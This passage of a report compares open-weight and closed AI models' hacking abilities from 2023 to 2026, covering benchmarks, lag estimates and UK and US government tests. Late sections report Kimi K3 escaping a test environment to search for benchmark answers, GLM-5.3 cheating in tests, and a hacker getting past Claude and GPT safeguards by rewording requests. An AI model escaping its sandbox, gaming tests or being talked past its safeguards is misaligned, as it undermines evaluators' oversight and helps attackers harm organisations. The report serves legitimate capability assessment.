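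Iozzo first ran all the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework for programming. Every model recognised the original code, presumably from its training data. On the other versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 did much worse than Opus. They took more turns, switched sooner to trying large numbers of random inputs, and were less likely to build a small program to test whether an input triggers the flaw.

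Iozzo then added a framework that directed the analysis in rounds of up to four turns, and ran each model ten times on each version. With the framework, the open-weight models closed most of the gap to Opus. The framework still ran on top of Claude Code, which may have put other companies' models at a slight disadvantage.

Changing the model could achieve as much. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5 and differs only in its later training, yet it matched Opus on all versions. The comparison is good evidence that later training matters. Iozzo goes further and concludes that it matters more than a model's architecture. The framework result is promising but narrow, since it rests on four versions of one flaw that has been public for more than twenty years.

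APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a test on a larger piece of real software, the OpenBSD operating system. The developer of the IronCurtain framework, who ran it with GLM-5.1, tried an early version on a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as the leading discovery of its closed Mythos model. The developer knew the code well, having added it to OpenBSD in 1998.

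This is weaker evidence for open-weight models than it may seem. The developer chose which code to search, and *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the version on the developer's own site, reports that the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 did the final validation with some manual steering. Even with the framework, a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow. GLM-5.1 was too large for the developer's own computer, so it ran on the hardware of its maker, Z.AI.

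Practitioners disagree about how long frameworks will matter for this work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, regards the framework as the lasting part of its bug-finding system and recommends designing it to work with any model. In that system, some agents each look for one class of flaw, and others then try to disprove what they report. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, points to the opposite experience at the firm Winfunc, whose earlier system gave models detailed instructions for tracing data through a program and judging whether an attacker could reach a flaw. Newer models do much of this unaided, so Winfunc is removing those instructions but keeping the parts that coordinate the work, discard duplicates and check whether each reported flaw is real.

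## How far open-weight models trailed closed ones, 2023 to 2026

For most of 2025, the best open-weight models were about six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. Scores measure the gap differently and have not shown the same trend. On some hard tests, the difference in scores was larger in mid-2026 than in any earlier comparison.

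### Points and months

The gap in points is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on one test. The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. For an open-weight model released on date t with score s:

gap in points = (best closed score on date t) − s

lag = t − (first date on which a closed model scored at least s)

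Because closed models improve in jumps, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months shrinks. If they improved by a steady r points a month, the gap would be about r times the lag. Suppose instead that the best closed model scores 40 in January, 50 in June and 80 in August. An open-weight model that scores 40 in June is 10 points and five months behind. One that scores 50 in September is 30 points behind but only three months late.

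Saturation can make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran in February 2026. An open-weight model that did the same in December 2026 would have an equal score but would have reached it ten months later.

Nobody can calculate the lag for a performance level until an open-weight model reaches it. After closed models jump ahead, only a minimum lag is known, and it grows until an open-weight model catches up.

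A gap in points doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points from January to May 2026, on an index of general ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart on the index, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

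### Pairs tested in the same framework

The table pairs the best open-weight model with the best closed model in each test from 2023 to 2025. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for PentestGPT, where they are percentages of steps completed within a break-in.

| Published | Framework and tasks | Open-weight model | Closed model | Closed lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | InterCode, ordinary Bash tasks | StarChat-16B, 24 | GPT-4, 49 | 25 |
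| 2024 | NYU framework, NYU CTF Bench | Llama 3 70B, 0 | GPT-4, 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | Cybench | Llama 3.1 405B, 7.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17.5 | 10 |
| 2024 | PentestGPT with a human operator | Llama 3.1 405B, 43 | GPT-4o, 34 | −9 |
| 2024 | HackSynth, picoCTF | Llama 3.1 70B, 22.5 | GPT-4o, 34.2 | 11.7 |
| 2025 | D-CIPHER, NYU CTF Bench | Llama 3.1 405B, 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 | 16 |
| 2025 | EnIGMA+, three benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3-0324, 30.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39.0 | 8.7 |
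| 2025 | CAISI's agent, Cybench | gpt-oss, 49.5 | GPT-5, 73.5 | 24 |
| 2025 | CAISI's agent, CVE-Bench | Kimi K2 Thinking, 50.5 | Claude Opus 4, 66.7 | 16.2 |

No open-weight model got a score on the CTF tasks in 2023, so that year's pair did not involve hacking. CVE-Bench, in the last row, uses publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software.

The last column shows no trend. The tests differ in difficulty, and models' scores are closer together on very hard or very easy tests. The five-point lead on NYU CTF Bench is small only because GPT-4 failed 95% of the challenges.

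Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a somewhat fairer comparison than percentage points. On Cybench in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds were 0.175/0.825 = 0.21 and Llama's were 0.075/0.925 = 0.08, a ratio of 2.6. In 2025, GPT-5's odds were 2.77 and gpt-oss's were 0.98, a ratio of 2.8. The closed model's advantage was therefore about the same in both years, and the rise in its lead from 10 points to 24 is no evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The 2024 ratio is very uncertain because Claude solved only seven tasks and Llama three.

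Some of GPT-5's lead may come from looking up answers rather than from skill. CAISI read the transcripts of its Cybench runs and found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer from the internet, and none in which DeepSeek's models did. If the three cases involved separate tasks that GPT-5 could not otherwise solve, they would account for 7.5 points of its 24-point lead.

### A minimum lag for early 2025

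Most of these experiments included too few closed models of different ages to measure the lag, but some give a minimum. In EnIGMA+, DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, solved 30.3% of the tasks, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2%. DeepSeek's model scored lower despite being five months newer, so its lag in that framework was more than five months.

The difference is about 22 of 323 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance unless the two models solved largely different tasks. The same test supports a longer minimum lag. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, both released in July 2025, scored lower than DeepSeek, so none of the nine open-weight models tested had caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months after its release. An untested model may have done so, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025.

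The measured lag can depend heavily on the benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss two and a half months later. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench, which suggests a lag of at most two and a half months. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored far lower than Opus 4 (42.2% against 66.7%), and Kimi K2 Thinking was still 16 points behind Opus 4 in November, so the lag there was more than five months. The longer estimate is more reliable because the Cybench scores differed by only one task.

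### The UK study of July 2026

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in July 2026. It chose two open-weight models that were candidates for the strongest when they were released, DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June 2026), and looked for the closed models they most resembled.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and was scored on its average success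 rate.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Based on the same result, the newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag between five and eight months.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must chain together many steps of an intrusion. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

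GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the best closed models of July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack.

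AISI's main estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate really describes GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months on the cyber range. The 2025 estimate comes from internal tests whose scores AISI has not published, and the two estimates overlap. The lag has probably shrunk, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

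The study also predates any open-weight equivalent of the closed models of April 2026. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

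Opus 4.5 is an expensive closed model, which partly explains the 45-fold cost difference between it and V4-Pro. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model that had the same score on CAISI's hacking benchmark. Across seven benchmarks, most of them not about hacking, V4-Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and it thinks this led it to underestimate them slightly. It has only a few ranges, so it regards their results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. A run that stalls may mean that the model lacks a particular skill or that it can't stick to a long plan, and step counts can't distinguish the two. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty.

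### The US government's estimates

CAISI began its work on this question in September 2025 by comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service. The gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

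By May 2026, CAISI was also estimating a lag. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Unlike a percentage, this score doesn't flatten out as models approach the top of one benchmark, as long as some tasks in the collection remain hard.

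DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's performance was closest to GPT-5's, so CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

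That figure covers five subjects, including hacking. The hacking part was a set of 285 difficult CTF challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved 32%. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest. These four scores alone show only that V4 Pro had not caught up with Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older.

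The estimates for 2026 vary considerably, even for a single model:

| Open-weight model | Who measured it | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its own choice | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
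| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek's own figure is the outlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some private ones, whereas a developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model. In the independent hacking results, open-weight models look closest to closed ones on short, separate tasks and furthest behind on long attacks.

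### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week. The weights were not yet available, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited AISI and CAISI to a few tests.

One was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a known vulnerability and earns credit for each stage of turning it into a working attack. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target.

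| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution (of 41) | not reported | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench scores as 32.2% and 76.2%. This 44-point gap is larger than any in the table for 2023 to 2025. If Kimi K3's true success rate on tasks like these were above about 7%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 41.

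UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the range in one of ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

How far Kimi K3 trailed closed models on the range depends on the measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and that Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, averaged 22. Kimi K3's average had just passed that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. Kimi K3 first completed the attack three months after Mythos Preview, though Mythos Preview had succeeded in three runs out of ten. It had not caught up with any of the leading models in completing the attack reliably.

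On the range, a jump in closed-model performance made the lag in months and the gap in steps diverge. The lag fell from nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 to about five for Kimi K3. But the best closed models had gone from 16 steps to 28.5 since February, and Kimi K3 was still 11.5 steps short of them.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much better at sustaining a long attack than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the company's test suites. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success.

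### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but much more training on top. Moonshot reported that it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark. The company had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

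*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily during training, although Moonshot was not aiming for that. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on all the material. The comparison used an in-house test of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. In this test, the agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

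The full version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. On the same test, K3 solved 33.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

All four percentages are consistent with a 21-task test on which the models solved 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the material removed. When two equally good models differ on only two tasks, half the time one model will solve both and the other neither, so the comparison can't show that the removal had any effect. The remaining training raised the score from K3's 7 tasks to 17, an improvement that is almost certainly real.

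This is some of the first direct evidence on whether a developer can leave hacking knowledge out of a model, and it is discouraging. It doesn't settle the question, because the removal began only after K3's base model had learned from general data. A developer who filtered from the start might keep more of it out, but the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo experiments suggest that others could restore some of the ability by fine-tuning.

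Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by arguing that the model gives attackers nothing new, because it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders benefit from open access. The first argument holds only if attackers can use those closed models freely, which depends on how well the safeguards on them work.

### GLM-5.3 and the closed models of late 2026

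Z.AI's GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model at hacking in September 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index that Epoch AI builds from hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if the two models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would be about five months behind, a slightly shorter lag. However, two models can both have this ability without scoring the same, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI.

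Closed models have moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a new cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with single sign-on, encrypted internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on "The Last Ones" in July, failed every time.

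AISI has announced no open-weight result on Zero Energy, so the lag can't be calculated yet. If the recent lag of four to eight months holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra there in 2027.

### Did the tests underestimate open-weight models?

Some people who use these models for security research think the official tests underrate them. They argue that GLM-5.2 loses track of its task in very long sessions and Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so a standard framework with a fixed limit suits both badly. They think a framework designed around these weaknesses would show a smaller gap with the best closed models than AISI found.

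This objection is worth taking seriously because formatting errors had held back earlier open-weight models, and a directed workflow closed most of the gap in Iozzo's bug-finding experiment. AISI agrees that the effect runs in the direction the objection claims, but expects it to be small.

The token limit is also tighter than it sounds, because the agent rereads its own history on each turn and those tokens count toward the limit. In May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and about 1.5 cents per million for text the model had already processed. A hundred million new tokens would have cost $174, but a run on the range cost $1.19, so nearly all the tokens must have been reread history. A wordier model builds up a longer history and reaches the limit after fewer actions.

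On the narrow tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI has published no such check for the range, where the objection is stronger.

When testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. That score came from a test of science questions, so the check could not detect a problem with how the model used tools over many turns.

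Better frameworks might also help closed models. AISI notes that its Zero Energy results could improve with a better framework, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent. Tuning changes the gap only if it helps one side more, and the evidence on that is mixed, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more from D-CIPHER than GPT-4 Turbo did. Tuning is also unlikely to explain the widest gaps, such as the one on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 would have needed to go from 0 to about 20 successes. The official estimates probably overstate the lag somewhat for long attacks and are about right for short tasks.

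The tests may also exaggerate the gap because AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an attacker would normally face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The best closed model an attacker can use may therefore be weaker than the test scores suggest.

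Safeguards do not always make much difference, though. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker presented the work as an authorised test. The two models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past every flag by using gentler wording.

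### Do CTF scores predict real intrusions?

Critics disagree about whether these tests overstate or understate how dangerous models are. Those who think the tests overstate it point out that a CTF challenge always has a solution, nobody is defending the target, and a failed attempt has no consequences. Even "The Last Ones" has an intended route. TechInformed makes this point about Kimi K3's single success, which showed that the model could complete the attack under test conditions but not how reliably it could attack a company.

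The results on Zero Energy support this view. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed an easier network with a planted route, but failed every run on Zero Energy, a hardened network without one. Even Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

The other group thinks the tests are harder than most real attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money and have no reason to attempt anything as hard as a typical CTF challenge while years-old flaws still work. If so, a model can fail the hardest tasks and still be useful to a criminal. Uren's case fits this argument, since the hacker was not very skilled and often gave only vague instructions.

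Uren adds that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, but nobody has tested this. The claim is more plausible for GLM-5.2, which AISI found performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber range.

Scores can also be wrong because a model cheated, as when GPT-5 found answers online. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers on the internet. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 broke rules in tests by Irregular and also succeeded in multistage attacks. Such cases make a score less reliable as a measure of the intended skill, but they are still concerning because breaking out of a test environment is itself a kind of intrusion.

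Tests on current software avoid some of these problems. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between Mozilla publishing the code for a security fix and Firefox users receiving it. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. A few months earlier, Kimi K3 had achieved no comparable result on Chrome's V8. But GLM-5.3 worked from published fixes, which show where the flaw is, and getting into a browser is only the first part of breaking into an organisation.

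Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that evaluators need to test agents on more than CTF challenges and undefended networks. In their earlier study at the research organisation RAND, people with up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved all of them in Claude Code, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, with hardly any guidance. The researchers want tests in which skilled defenders try to detect and stop the agent, but acknowledge that these would be expensive and the results would depend on who was defending.

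Existing scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting break-ins. If one model solves far more tasks than another under the same conditions, it is probably better at hacking. But the number of real organisations either model could break into depends mostly on things these tests leave out, such as how quickly targets install updates and whether anyone monitors the network.
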